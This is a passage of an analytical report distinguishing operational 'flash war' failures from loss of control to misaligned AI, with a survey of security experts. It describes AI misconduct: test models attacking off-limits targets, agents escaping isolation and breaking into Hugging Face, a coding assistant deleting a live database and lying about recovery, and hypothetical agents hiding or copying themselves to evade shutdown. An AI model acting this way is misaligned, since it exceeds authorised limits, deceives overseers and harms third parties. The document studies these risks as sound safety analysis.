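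The UK's AI Security Institute had found similar behaviour in GPT-6 Astra, the earlier model, before its release. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra sometimes continued after being told explicitly that the targets were off limits. The tests harmed no real system and were run without OpenAI's usual safeguards. The institute said that the model's awareness of being in a simulation could have influenced some of its behaviour. The figures therefore don't show how often the released product would carry out such attacks.

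Under the Safety Report's definition, nobody lost control of GPT-6.1 Astra, since OpenAI could examine the model and decide not to release it. The Senate bill's broader definition might well cover the case, because the model acted beyond its intended scope. The case supports the sceptics' view that testing can catch a misaligned system before the public gets it. OpenAI plans to use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, after investigating the cause of the problems. But it is less confident about the future, and according to Engadget, it has written that the industry has not "solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

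## How to tell the two apart, and cases that resist sorting

When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, its testers could compare the model's actions with its instructions. Investigators might find this much harder after a war or a major accident, because a hasty exchange between machines and a system with an unintended goal could leave similar evidence. Four tests help to tell them apart. Each involves changing one feature of a case and considering whether the harm would still happen.

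- *Goal test:* does the harm need a goal nobody intended? Replace the system with one that is just as fast and capable but pursues only what its makers and users want.
- *Correction test:* does the system act against correction? Suppose that a valid order to stop reaches it. An automatic air-defence battery stops, while a misaligned agent might hide or copy itself elsewhere.
- *Time test:* would more time for human review prevent it? Give the people in charge a day instead of ninety seconds.
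- *Agreement test:* would agreement between rival states prevent it? Suppose that the governments sign a sensible agreement and keep it.

The goal test separates most cases, because only misaligned-AI loss of control requires an unintended goal. The correction test shows how serious a misaligned case is, since a system with the wrong goal is much less dangerous if it stops when told. The time and agreement tests are about remedies.

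| Case | Needs an unintended goal? | Acts against correction? | Would more time prevent it? | Would agreement between rivals prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two air defences fire at each other across a strait | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| An agent deletes fault reports and copies itself to a rented server | Yes | Yes | Not once it has copied itself | No |
| A Patriot crew shoots down an allied Tornado | No | No | Probably | No |
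| Language models escalate in a simulated crisis | Not shown | Not tested | Unclear | Unclear |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Probably | They evaded limits | Only if someone was watching | No |
| A commander trusts a misaligned adviser | Yes | Yes, by misleading reviewers | Sometimes | It might limit the damage |
| People gradually hand over decisions | No | No | Only if they used it | Partly |

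The Tornado case shows that the agreement test isn't enough on its own. Britain and the United States were allies, so a treaty between rivals would not have stopped the Patriot from shooting down the Tornado, but nobody would call the Patriot misaligned. The correction test can also mislead. There is no sign that anyone told the program that sold futures in May 2010 to stop, but it might seem to have resisted correction because it kept selling as the market fell.

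### Language models in simulated crises

Several researchers have put language models in charge of imaginary countries. An early example is *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), in which eight copies of the same model ran eight countries for fourteen simulated days. Each day the copies chose from 27 actions, ranging from diplomatic visits to nuclear strikes. The instructions said these actions would have real-world consequences and did not mention a simulation.

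The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama-2-Chat and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm. They ran ten simulations for each model in each of three opening situations: a neutral one, an invasion and a cyberattack. They gave every action a severity level *x* from 1 to 6 and calculated its escalation score as 2^*x* − 4, so a de-escalatory action scored −2, a violent one 28 and a nuclear one 60.

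No model became significantly less escalatory over the two weeks in any of the three situations. GPT-3.5's average score in the neutral situation rose from about 10 to 26. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. About 7 per cent of GPT-4-Base's actions were nuclear, and its written reasoning for one was "We have it! Let's use it." Only 0.21 per cent of GPT-3.5's actions in the neutral situation were nuclear, but each simulation included so many actions that this averaged 1.2 nuclear actions per run.

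These models are now several generations old. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in a more elaborate game in which two models played the leaders of rival nuclear superpowers. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They chose simultaneously from about thirty options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The tournament had 21 games and 329 turns.

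At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meaning limited strikes short of all-out war, in 95 per cent of the games. Threats of strategic nuclear attack occurred in 76 per cent, and all-out nuclear war occurred three times. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear actions, which in Payne's count include threats.

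The two studies' results do not show that language models became far more warlike between 2024 and 2026. Rivera and colleagues reported the share of actions that were nuclear, while Payne reported the share of games with at least one nuclear strike, which gives a higher figure for the same behaviour. Payne's games also began with two nuclear powers already in a crisis, whereas one of the earlier study's scenarios began with no crisis.

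It isn't clear that either study found an unintended goal. Payne's models were playing national leaders in a contest with winners and losers, and some scenarios included a warning that the opportunity might not come again. A model that escalates under those conditions may be playing its assigned role well.

The best candidate for an unintended goal in Payne's study is GPT-5.2's restraint. In games without a deadline, it rarely used nuclear weapons and lost to the other two models every time. Payne suspects that it had learned to value avoiding escalation more than winning, because human raters reward harmless answers during training, though he acknowledges that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this. If he is right, its goal differed from the one the game gave it, in a way most people would welcome.

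GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in all its games with a deadline. The deadline made defeat final after a certain turn, so the model had more to lose by waiting. This resembles the familiar danger of haste, but the model did not have less time to think. Payne notes that only certain scenarios had deadlines, so he could not fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the story.

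Gemini deliberately chose one of the three all-out wars in Payne's game. The game also included random accidents that replaced a model's chosen action with a more violent one, and only the affected side knew. According to the main text, such accidents caused GPT-5.2's two all-out wars, but according to some footnotes, GPT-5.2 chose that option. If the main text is right, those two wars were operational failures, because a simulated fault took the conflict further than either player had decided to go.

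A clearer test for misalignment would be to give a model an order that conflicts with winning, such as an order never to use nuclear weapons without a human president's approval. Researchers could then see whether the model obeyed the order while losing or looked for a way around it.

Simulations also differ from deployments. Payne calls his scenarios "deliberately artificial" and writes that no one proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) responds to his study by arguing that political leaders would never surrender the most important decision of their lives, or blindly follow a machine's advice against their own judgement. It cites a study of more than 9,000 Chinese military requests for AI-related proposals, none of which involved nuclear decisions. The requests are useful evidence about ordinary procurement,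 though a secret project might not appear in published requests.

A model's response also depends on how researchers put the question. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine models in the study took part once researchers presented the same decision as a move in an academic game. A high rate of nuclear use in a game may therefore be a poor guide to how a model would answer a worried official.

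These objections are strong reasons not to treat 95 per cent as a forecast. They are less reassuring about AI that only advises, because Rivera and colleagues warned that users may come to rely on it too much.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could carry out cyberattacks when some of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI says that the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July and that it realised on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, investigated independently and reported in August that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from each other had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

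METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored, and were less interested in stealing the answers. If so, they had no evident wish to harm Hugging Face or gain power. They resemble the invented agent that wanted a clean monitoring page, because both cared about the measure of success in a way their operators did not intend. The answer to the goal test is therefore "probably". It is uncertain because investigators can only infer a motive from what the agents did and wrote, and an agent's written reasoning may not show what drove its behaviour.

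The agents evaded limits by escaping their isolation and attacking a company outside the test. This differs from resisting an order to stop, and METR's finding about their motive does not suggest that they wanted to keep running for its own sake. The case would not count as loss of control under the International AI Safety Report's definition, because OpenAI could contain the agents without ruinous cost. It probably would under the RAND definition, because oversight failed to constrain them. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) lists it among recent "loss of control incidents".

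The attack lasted for days, so speed was not the main problem. A person watching the agents would have had time to intervene, and slower agents would have helped only if somebody had been watching. An agreement between states would have been irrelevant to a test inside one company.

But suppose the agents had broken into a foreign military network instead. Its owners would have seen a large, coordinated attack from American computers and might well have blamed the American government. OpenAI needed a week after the attack ended to work out that its agents were probably responsible, and a government in a crisis might not wait that long. The break-in would still have begun with an unintended goal, but any war that followed could have spread through the mistakes and haste that strategists have studied since 1914. Hotlines and incident agreements might then have helped, even though they could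 not have prevented the first attack.

### A misaligned adviser and a trusting commander

The misaligned warning system imagined earlier, which learned to get its alerts past reviewers, combines the two dangers more closely. The harm occurs only if the system has an unintended goal, because an aligned system would not exaggerate the evidence, and if a commander accepts the alert, perhaps because of automation bias or because he has only ten minutes to decide. Correcting either fault could prevent the disaster, so it makes little sense to ask which one "really" caused it.

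More time to check would still help less with a misaligned system than with an ordinary fault. Suppose that hurried officers accept five out of ten false alerts, whatever produced them. An extra hour might cut that to one in ten for alerts from a broken sensor, but only to four in ten for alerts from the misaligned system.

If longer reviews catch most false alerts in this invented example, the problem is probably haste or ordinary error. If reviewers keep approving false alerts even with plenty of time, and the alerts seem to fit each reviewer's habits, investigators should suspect that training has rewarded the system for persuading people. They should then check the raw data through a channel the system can't influence.

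There is little direct evidence about how officers respond to an AI adviser that has a hidden reason to mislead them. Rivera and colleagues were worried about over-reliance, which could happen even with an aligned adviser. The experiments on automation bias used advice that was wrong at random, and the Patriot's labels were wrong because of how people had programmed it. Researchers would learn more from an exercise that includes a misleading adviser of this kind and varies how much time officers have to find out.

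Rival governments could make a single false alert less likely to lead to war by agreeing, for example, to consult each other before raising their nuclear alert levels. The AI adviser would still be misaligned, and might later mislead its users about whether the other side was keeping the agreement.

### Handing over decisions little by little

Passive loss of control, in which people hand over decisions and stop overseeing them, is harder still to classify. Suppose a defence ministry lets AI systems plan its supply deliveries, then choose which intelligence reports officers read, and eventually decide how to distribute its forces. Each system does what the ministry wants, and each change saves money. If a tenth of the remaining officers who can do the work unaided leave every year and nobody replaces them, about 12 per cent will be left after twenty years. By then the ministry still has the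 legal power to switch the systems off but can't run its forces without them.

The table gives "no" for both the goal test and the correction test, yet the ministry can no longer correct course. People have lost the knowledge they would need to take over again, though no system resists correction. More time for review would help only if officers used it to keep that knowledge, which costs money every year and seems unnecessary while everything works.

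*Reframing AI Loss of Control* describes similar accounts of society as a whole. Kulveit and colleagues argued in 2025 that economies, cultures and states could each drift away from what people want as AI gradually replaces human participation. Governments and companies now have to take some account of people because they depend on people's labour, taxes or support. If they need people less, that incentive weakens, even if each AI system does what its owner wants. In a 2024 paper, Bales distinguished AI that dominates people from AI that merely leaves them unable to get what they want, or that determines humanity's future without them.

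Gradual handover need not involve force or a crisis, so it fits the operational sense no better than the misaligned one and is best treated as a separate case. It can still make both dangers worse, because officers who have lost the habit of judging for themselves would be less likely to stop a flash war or notice a misaligned adviser. Rival states could reduce the pressure to automate by agreeing to keep some decisions in human hands, but each would also need its own reasons to maintain the skills those decisions require.

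### The case for a single category

The many mixed cases may suggest that the two senses belong together. The sociologist Charles Perrow gave one reason in *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that serious accidents are bound to happen in systems that are tightly coupled and whose parts interact in complex ways, because small faults combine in ways nobody foresaw. Extra safety devices may make matters worse, because they add parts that can interact.

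Bracken described nuclear forces in much the same terms, and Perrow's theory also seems to fit 1,200 AI agents that exchange messages on a hidden board. If accidents come from the structure of the whole system, it may not matter much whether one part has a faulty sensor or a faulty goal. In either case, an engineer who wants fewer disasters should simplify the system and loosen the connections between its parts.

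Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe made a related argument in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019). They objected to dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse, because that division draws attention to the last step before the harm. They added structural risks, which arise when a technology changes people's incentives and surroundings. For example, AI that makes it easier to find an enemy's hidden missiles could make war more likely even if it works perfectly and nobody misuses it. On this view, the two dangers are different results of the same competitive pressure, which can lead a government to set its air defences to fire automatically and a company to release an agent before it understands the agent's goals.

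Stix and colleagues also bring different causes together. They describe a future "state of vulnerability", in which an AI system has, or could get, enough ability, access and permission to cause a disaster. They propose two triggers for such a disaster, misalignment and what they call pure malfunction, an ordinary failure that does not involve a wrong goal. Their example of pure malfunction is older language models that, when asked about one very rare string of letters, explained the word "distribute" instead. Solving alignment would therefore not be enough to prevent a disaster, because a system with the right goals could still malfunction and cause one.

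The researchers classify outcomes by how much harm they do and how hard they are to contain, regardless of cause. A *deviation* causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. *Bounded* loss of control does great damage and is hard, though possible, to contain. *Strict* loss of control is permanent and ends in human extinction. They placed the line between deviation and bounded loss at about $1.4 billion of economic damage, adapted from a US government threshold for a national-level event. A war with the same cost would rank the same on their scale whether it was started by two air defence systems that reacted too quickly or by a misaligned system.

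The scale is less informative than its two axes suggest, because the researchers used the same estimate of economic damage for both severity and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt). A brief but very costly disaster would therefore score as highly persistent. The researchers acknowledge that severity and persistence can differ, and treat the estimates as a rough guide.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* makes perhaps the most thorough case for a single concept. It defines control as people's ability to achieve their goals. A farmer who controls his fields well and has a good harvest will still go hungry if he can't cook. On this definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it, because an AI system might disrupt something they depend on, such as the food supply. The governments on either side of the strait and the operators of the runaway agent have then suffered the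 same kind of loss, since none of them can achieve what they set out to do.

### Why the distinction still matters

These arguments show that the two dangers can have common causes and equally bad results. That may be all a government needs to know for some purposes, such as deciding how much food to store for emergencies, but preventing a disaster also requires knowing what would stop it.

Stix and colleagues' approach would miss the clearest operational cases. They write that loss of control is implausible "absent a malfunction", counting misalignment as a kind of malfunction. In the exchange across the strait, both air defences worked as designed and neither had an unintended goal. An inspector who checked them for malfunction and misalignment would approve both systems, even though their exchange would kill people on both shores.

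Their claim that most paths from a state of vulnerability eventually lead to loss of control also depends on the risk staying high enough for long enough. If the chance of a disaster is 1 per cent every year, it reaches about 40 per cent over fifty years. If it starts at 1 per cent and halves each year as people learn, the total never exceeds about 2 per cent. Judging which is more realistic requires considering each trigger separately. Engineers usually learn from ordinary malfunctions, because they can reproduce and repair a fault that has appeared once. They may learn less from a misaligned system that behaves well whenever they examine it.

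The four requirements for control in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* can be used to separate the cases: people's ability to set and change their goals; a working cycle of sensing, deciding and acting; enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way; and sufficiently compatible goals among the parts of their system. In the strait, the cycle was too slow. With the runaway agent, the goals were incompatible. A gradual handover mostly reduces people's capacity. So even with a single concept of control, explaining what went wrong requires distinguishing between these requirements.

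Perrow's advice to simplify and loosen systems is useful against both dangers, but it would help more in the strait than with the runaway agent, as the time test shows. Alignment research would help less in the strait, because even if it gave every battery exactly the goals its government wants, two hostile governments could still want their batteries to fire back immediately.

The distinction also matters for judging beliefs. A general may think a flash war is fairly likely and a runaway AI absurd, while a computer scientist may think the reverse. Both could answer yes to a survey question about whether AI could cause a loss of control, even though they disagree about which kind is likely.

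Some cases will always fall between the two categories, but the tests are still useful because they show which combination of remedies a mixed case needs. The misaligned adviser requires independent data and more time to decide, while the break-in at Hugging Face mainly required better isolation and closer monitoring.

### How conflict could put misaligned systems into use

The two dangers can also cause each other. A misaligned agent could set off a crisis between states, as in the example of the foreign military network. Kempkey and colleagues examine the reverse case, in which armed conflict makes loss of control to misaligned AI more likely. Their August 2026 paper covers wars other than those between great powers, including civil wars and proxy wars, in which outside powers support opposing sides.

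Military conflict could make losing control of a misaligned AI system more likely in at least two ways. First, a government or armed group that fears defeat may deploy a system before anyone has tested its goals properly, especially if safety work is slow or makes the system less capable. Second, it may give the system wider permissions. A state that has lost many of its officials in a long war might let AI coordinate its forces or analyse its intelligence without a person approving each step. A misaligned system would have more information and more power to act on its hidden aims.

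Third, war could make the problem harder to notice and correct. Inspectors may have no reliable information from a combat zone. If they see something suspicious, they may not be able to tell whether a misaligned system, an enemy or a human mistake caused it. Even if they identify the cause correctly, there may be nobody with both the authority and the physical access to shut the system down.

The paper's section on loss of control also includes a danger that need not involve misalignment. It warns that failures such as unintended escalation may arise only from interactions among the many AI systems and people in a war. That is much closer to a flash war than to the section's opening definition of loss of control, which concerns autonomous systems whose objectives people can't reliably predict, constrain or override. There is a reason to discuss both, since either could be hard to detect in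 wartime. But a reader who wanted to know how war affects misaligned systems in particular would have to separate them.

Invented figures can illustrate how the links could build on each other. Suppose that in peacetime the chance that a state uses a dangerously misaligned system is 5 per cent, the chance that it then gives the system wide permissions is 20 per cent, and the chance that nobody stops it in time is 50 per cent. The chance of all three is 0.5 per cent. If war raises these figures to 10, 40 and 60 per cent, the combined chance becomes 2.4 per cent, nearly five times as high. But if war instead lowers the first figure to 2 per cent, because commanders become wary of untested systems, the combined chance is again about 0.5 per cent, even with the wider permissions and poorer monitoring of wartime.

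Kempkey and colleagues take that possibility seriously. Armed forces may prefer slower, reliable systems when a failure could lose a battle, and good alignment may not reduce performance much. AI could strengthen a weak state's administration if it helps officials rather than replacing them, and satellite images may make combat zones easier to monitor. They are also unsure whether war would add much to the existing pressure from commercial and political competition.

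They call this the most speculative of the paper's three main hypotheses and decline to estimate the risk because they think any figures would imply false precision. There is little direct evidence of how conflict affects loss of control, and all three routes depend on smaller states or armed groups acquiring dangerously capable AI systems. They present the hypothesis as a priority for further research.

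## What security experts endorsed when they endorsed loss-of-control risk

People can agree on the words "loss of control" while fearing different things, so we can tell what security experts endorsed only from the exact wording they were shown and their answers to related questions.

### One phrase for several dangers

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, used the phrase "loss of control" in the subtitle of *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. He argued that armed forces were adopting technologies so complex, opaque and novel that they should expect "accidents, emergent effects, and sabotage". He wrote that the American national security establishment would "lose control of what it creates" on a number of occasions.

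Danzig writes about officials losing control of a technology, whereas Lebow wrote about leaders losing control of a crisis. Danzig's subject includes synthetic biology and accidental releases of pathogens and radiation as well as computers. His phrase "emergent effects" could describe two air defence systems that trigger each other or an AI system that has learned an unintended goal, but he never mentions such goals in his executive summary.

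Danzig had reason to merge the two senses into a wider category, because his argument hardly depended on the kind of accident. Deterrence discourages attacks but does not prevent accidents, so a country can gain military superiority and still become less safe. He wanted the United States to plan for failures, design systems that recover from them, and agree with its opponents on reporting systems and contingency plans. He thought that keeping humans in the loop was "of little and declining benefit". An officer who agreed with all this in 2018 had accepted that new military technology would go wrong in unplanned ways, but not necessarily that a machine might resist being switched off.

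*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, also uses one phrase for several dangers, but lists them separately. In a passage that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues quote in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, it describes three ways to lose control. Militaries and companies may gradually hand so many decisions to automation that "humans no longer have meaningful control", somebody may deliberately release a powerful system, or automated AI research may advance faster than its safeguards. The last is closest to the misaligned sense, but someone who believes only in the first can still claim to take loss of control seriously.

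Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside had separated the dangers more clearly in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which treated automated warfare as part of an AI race and gave "rogue AIs" their own category. Schmidt, a former chair of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Board, used the phrase more narrowly in a December 2025 article about Henry Kissinger's worries about AI. He warned that "even well-intentioned users could lose control over their AI systems". This refers to losing control of a system rather than a battle, but it could describe either a system with the wrong goal or one that has simply broken.

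The vaguest wording is in a short Royal Australian Air Force item on AI in warfare, which states that "escalating proliferation risks and weak governance signal a growing loss of control". This seems to mean that governments are losing control over who has the technology, which is neither of the two senses. The item also links loss of control with deception and weaponisation. "Deception" could refer to a model that misleads its operators or to a propagandist who uses a model to mislead others. The proposed remedy is coordinated action by the AI industry, which would be of little use once two states were already exchanging fire.

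### A survey of 111 practitioners

The most direct evidence of what security experts believe comes from a survey that the think tank IST ran with backing from the Future of Life Institute (FLI). *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of 111 American practitioners and specialists. Of these, 87 per cent worked or had worked for the US government, typically for about ten years. The group included retired generals and former assistant secretaries.

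IST sent 350 invitations through professional networks, asked participants to suggest others, and offered $150 for a completed survey. It collected answers from 30 April to 15 July 2026. OpenAI realised five days after the survey closed that its agents had probably broken into Hugging Face, so the discovery could not have influenced the answers, although the report discusses the incident alongside them.

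IST surveyed a convenience sample, made up of people it could reach, and did not try to represent the whole profession. More than 93 per cent of respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that their sample probably contains too many people who are interested in AI risks. FLI also has a position on the subject. In October 2025 it published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely.

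Non-response could make a large difference to this result. In the survey, 87 per cent of respondents put the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years at 10 per cent or more. If only 40 per cent of the 239 people who did not take part would have said the same, the figure for all 350 would be about 55 per cent, still a majority but a much smaller one.

The wording is a bigger problem. According to the report, IST asked for the probability of AI "operating outside human control within ten years". The report defines AGI-like systems as matching human knowledge and intelligence in all domains, and ASI-like systems as significantly surpassing them. But it does not define "outside human control" or reproduce the questionnaire, so readers can't tell whether respondents received any further explanation.

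The report also uses several phrases for what may be different things. It describes answers about AI outside human control as the odds of "losing control". Its cybersecurity section calls a system that has exceeded its intended scope a "rogue cyber AI". A programming assistant that edits a file outside its task has exceeded its scope, but few people would call it rogue.

These are the answers that bear most directly on what respondents meant:

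| Question | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is AI to operate outside human control within ten years? | General sample | Median 33 per cent; middle half from 15 to 75 per cent |
| How likely is an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050? | General sample | 26 per cent said at least 10 per cent |
| How likely is AI-driven extinction within 50 years? | General sample | A majority said below 1 per cent |
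| What are the main concerns about AI in the armed forces? | General sample | 62 per cent had decision cycles beyond human command in their top three |
| What are the main AI risks to nuclear weapons systems? | 42 people, mostly defence and weapons experts | Erroneous or ambiguous AI recommendations and automation bias, each in the top three of 62 per cent |
| Could operators regain control of an AI system that exceeded its intended scope in cyberspace? | 42 people, mostly cybersecurity experts | 48 per cent said it depends entirely on implementation |

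### Were they thinking of war?

Perhaps the respondents were thinking of military crises when they estimated the chance that AI would operate outside human control. Their answers about military AI are what one would expect from readers of Bracken or Scharre, and none of the dangers they named requires an AI to have an unintended goal. They were most worried that AI would speed up operations beyond human command and control, followed by fully autonomous lethal systems and enemy AI that erodes American superiority. They also worried about swarms and about system failures that start an unintended escalation.

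Respondents to the optional nuclear questions also worried about mistakes and excessive trust. In their comments, they mentioned a nuclear launch "from errant data" and described AI as "a single point of failure in warning". One feared that a weaker state would build an AI-enabled dead hand that malfunctioned. Half thought the risks of bringing AI into nuclear command outweighed the benefits, and 21 per cent took a positive view.

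But a person can fear a flash war and still think of a runaway AI when asked about AI outside human control. IST asked that question in a section on general risks and AI timelines, where respondents also estimated when AI would match human intelligence. The section on warfare, with its questions about decision cycles, came later. The phrase also fits a runaway system better, because in a flash war the fighting is outside human control even though each machine may be doing what its owner set it up to do.

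The respondents' backgrounds make a purely military reading even less likely. Fifty-five per cent had expertise in technology or technology policy, and 35 per cent in defence, command or weapons. With so much AI policy experience among them, many must have come across the AI safety meaning of "loss of control". Some of the defence specialists may still have had military crises in mind, and the published figures do not separate their estimates from everyone else's.

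The ranking of military risks is also weaker evidence than it looks, because respondents chose from a list that IST wrote. None of the concerns the report discusses is about an AI system that resists correction. If the list had no such option, anyone who feared this most would have had to choose the nearest alternative, perhaps autonomous weapons. All respondents also saw the options in the same order, which may have favoured those at the top.

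The experts agreed most strongly on human authority. Asked which red lines they would propose, 96 per cent said that people must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and 89 per cent said that AI should not autonomously control nuclear command systems. Someone who fears a false alarm and someone who fears a misaligned AI adviser could both support these limits, so support for them does not show how the experts understood "outside human control".

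### Did they expect to get control back?

Respondents may instead have expected AI to escape human control for a time, do some harm and then be contained. Their low estimates of extinction seem to support this. If AI has a 33 per cent chance of operating outside human control and the chance of extinction is below 1 per cent, extinction would follow in less than about 3 per cent of cases where humans lose control.

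Dividing the extinction estimate by the loss-of-control estimate would work for one person who gave both, but it doesn't work for the group's medians, because the people in the middle on one question may not be in the middle on the other. Suppose that five people put loss of control at 5, 10, 33, 80 and 90 per cent, and extinction at 0.1, 0.1, 0.5, 20 and 40 per cent, in the same order. The medians are 33 and 0.5 per cent, which suggests that extinction would follow about 1.5 per cent of losses of control. But if the last two people expect extinction only after a loss of control in the next ten years, they put the chance that extinction would follow such a loss at 25 and 44 per cent.

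The totals still support a limited conclusion, assuming that roughly the same people answered both questions. If 87 per cent put the chance of loss of control at 10 per cent or more, and over half put the chance of extinction below 1 per cent, at least 37 per cent must have done both. Their answers imply a chance below 1 in 10 that a loss of control within ten years would lead to extinction within fifty.

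So more than a third of the respondents seem to have endorsed a substantial risk of loss of control without expecting it to end in extinction, at least within fifty years. On the scale in Stix and colleagues' *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), they probably had in mind one of the two less severe degrees, a deviation or a bounded loss, rather than strict loss of control. A misaligned system or an operational failure could cause either. The low estimates of extinction are therefore some evidence of how severe a loss they expected, but almost no evidence of what they thought would cause it.

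There is some direct evidence on recovery, but only for cyberspace. None of those who answered the question were highly confident that operators could regain control of an AI system that had exceeded its intended scope, 28 per cent were somewhat confident, and 26 per cent were not confident or thought it might be impossible. The largest group said it depended entirely on implementation, which was a sensible answer because the question did not describe the system. Stix and colleagues likewise argue that people should manage the danger partly through where they deploy a system, what resources it can reach and what they authorise it to do.

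The question about catastrophe cannot replace one about lasting loss of control, because an AI-caused disaster that kills more than 10 million people could begin with a terrorist who uses AI to design a pathogen. Among respondents, 72 per cent ranked adversarial misuse, including AI-enabled biological and cyber weapons, among the top three threats to the United States, so a high estimate of catastrophe may reflect fear of what people will do with AI.

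In the report's foreword, the retired general Jack Shanahan and IST's chief executive, Philip Reiner, write that a majority of respondents put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they personally find acceptable. The figure is 61 per cent, but it covers only the 56 people who gave concrete answers to both questions, so it represents about 34 people, or 31 per cent of all 111 respondents. Of those asked for an acceptable level, 24 per cent said they were too uncertain to give one. The result shows serious concern among people willing to put numbers on both the risk and the level they would accept, but it doesn't show that most respondents think the risk of losing control of AI is unacceptable.

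### One question, several readings

The estimates of AI operating outside human control were bunched at the high and low ends, possibly because respondents understood the question differently. Very few of them may therefore have believed the figure was close to 33 per cent.

A respondent's answer could depend heavily on how they read the question, as a case in Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' *AI Loss of Control Risk* shows. In 2025 an AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database despite repeated instructions not to change anything. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records, which hid the deletion, and wrongly told its users that they could not restore the data. People discovered the deception, and the incident was soon over. For a respondent who counted this as AI operating outside human control, the correct answer was close to 100 per cent, because the event had already happened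 before the survey began. Someone who counted only a permanent loss of control over very powerful AI might reasonably have answered 5 per cent.

Suppose that, out of 100 people, 45 take the broad reading and answer 80 per cent, 45 take the strict reading and answer 10 per cent, and the other ten answer 33 per cent. The median is 33 per cent, although only ten people gave that answer. If everyone had taken the strict reading, the median might have been 10 per cent, even if nobody's beliefs about AI were different.

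Real disagreement about the future could produce the same pattern. The median respondent expected AGI-like systems around 2032, well within the ten years, but twenty people thought AI would never reach the ASI-like level. People who agreed on what "outside human control" meant could still give very different answers if some expected superintelligence soon and others thought today's systems were overrated. Respondents also disagreed about whether there would be reliable warning signs before AGI, with 39 per cent confident, 5 per cent very confident and 39 per cent sceptical.

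The written comments show that the defence, intelligence and technology specialists in the survey had different things in mind, and not all were thinking of battlefield speed. Some feared that people would gradually stop overseeing AI, and one worried about "what redundancies AI silently eliminated, and what human skills atrophied". Others wrote about systems that behave unexpectedly because their objectives are misaligned, or about the government losing responsibility for its systems. In a separate question on threats to the United States, 39 per cent put the gradual surrender of human agency in their top three.

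It's hard to say how common each view was. According to the report's overview, most respondents thought the security community paid too little attention to misalignment and the erosion of oversight, but the detailed finding attributes such concerns to "a smaller but insistent group". Comments were optional, and people who felt strongly were probably more likely to write them. The researchers used language models to help identify themes, then read the responses themselves. Their published summary doesn't link each comment to its writer's probability estimate.

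Shanahan and Reiner acknowledge in the foreword that the community can't agree on whether a loss of control would be visible before it mattered, or "what form it would take". They treat this as uncertainty about AI, and some of it surely is. But respondents who imagined different forms were also estimating the probabilities of different events, so a single median is hard to interpret.

In a future survey, researchers could separate the explanations by asking about each event in its own question. They could ask how likely automated forces are to escalate a conflict before commanders can stop them, and how likely an AI system with an unintended goal is to evade shutdown for more than a month. A third question could ask about an irreversible loss of control. Researchers could also give the original wording to a random half of the sample and a precise definition to the other half. With about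 55 people in each half, and about half of them giving an estimate above some chosen level, the margin of error on the difference would be roughly 19 percentage points. The experiment would therefore detect only a large effect of the wording, but the present results don't rule one out.

Until somebody does this, differing interpretations are the most plausible explanation for at least part of the spread. A purely operational reading does not fit well with the question's wording or its place in the survey. At least a third of respondents gave answers consistent with expecting a limited or recoverable loss, but they could include people worried about misaligned systems as well as ordinary failures. The survey is good evidence that these practitioners take seriously the possibility of AI escaping human control, but much weaker evidence that they had the same possibility in mind.

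### Whom players suspected in simulated crises

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a crisis exercise that the institute ran in Washington on 8 April 2025. Participants played American agencies, such as the CIA and the State Department, and foreign governments, including China's. They had to decide what was happening before anyone told them which danger they faced. They first received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI laboratory. Later they saw signs of foreign interference and learned that China might have developed AGI.

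The account does not identify whom the players blamed, but it describes their struggle to verify the intelligence and decide on a proportionate response. One participant, Peter Huang, said afterwards that there was "no plan, no manual" for any of these situations. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that two exercises with elements of a loss-of-control incident revealed "a very real knowledge and perception gap" about the consequences. Players might have misunderstood the phrase, or understood it but known too little about AI. Because the scenario included evidence of foreign involvement, a player could also have suspected China without confusing the two senses.

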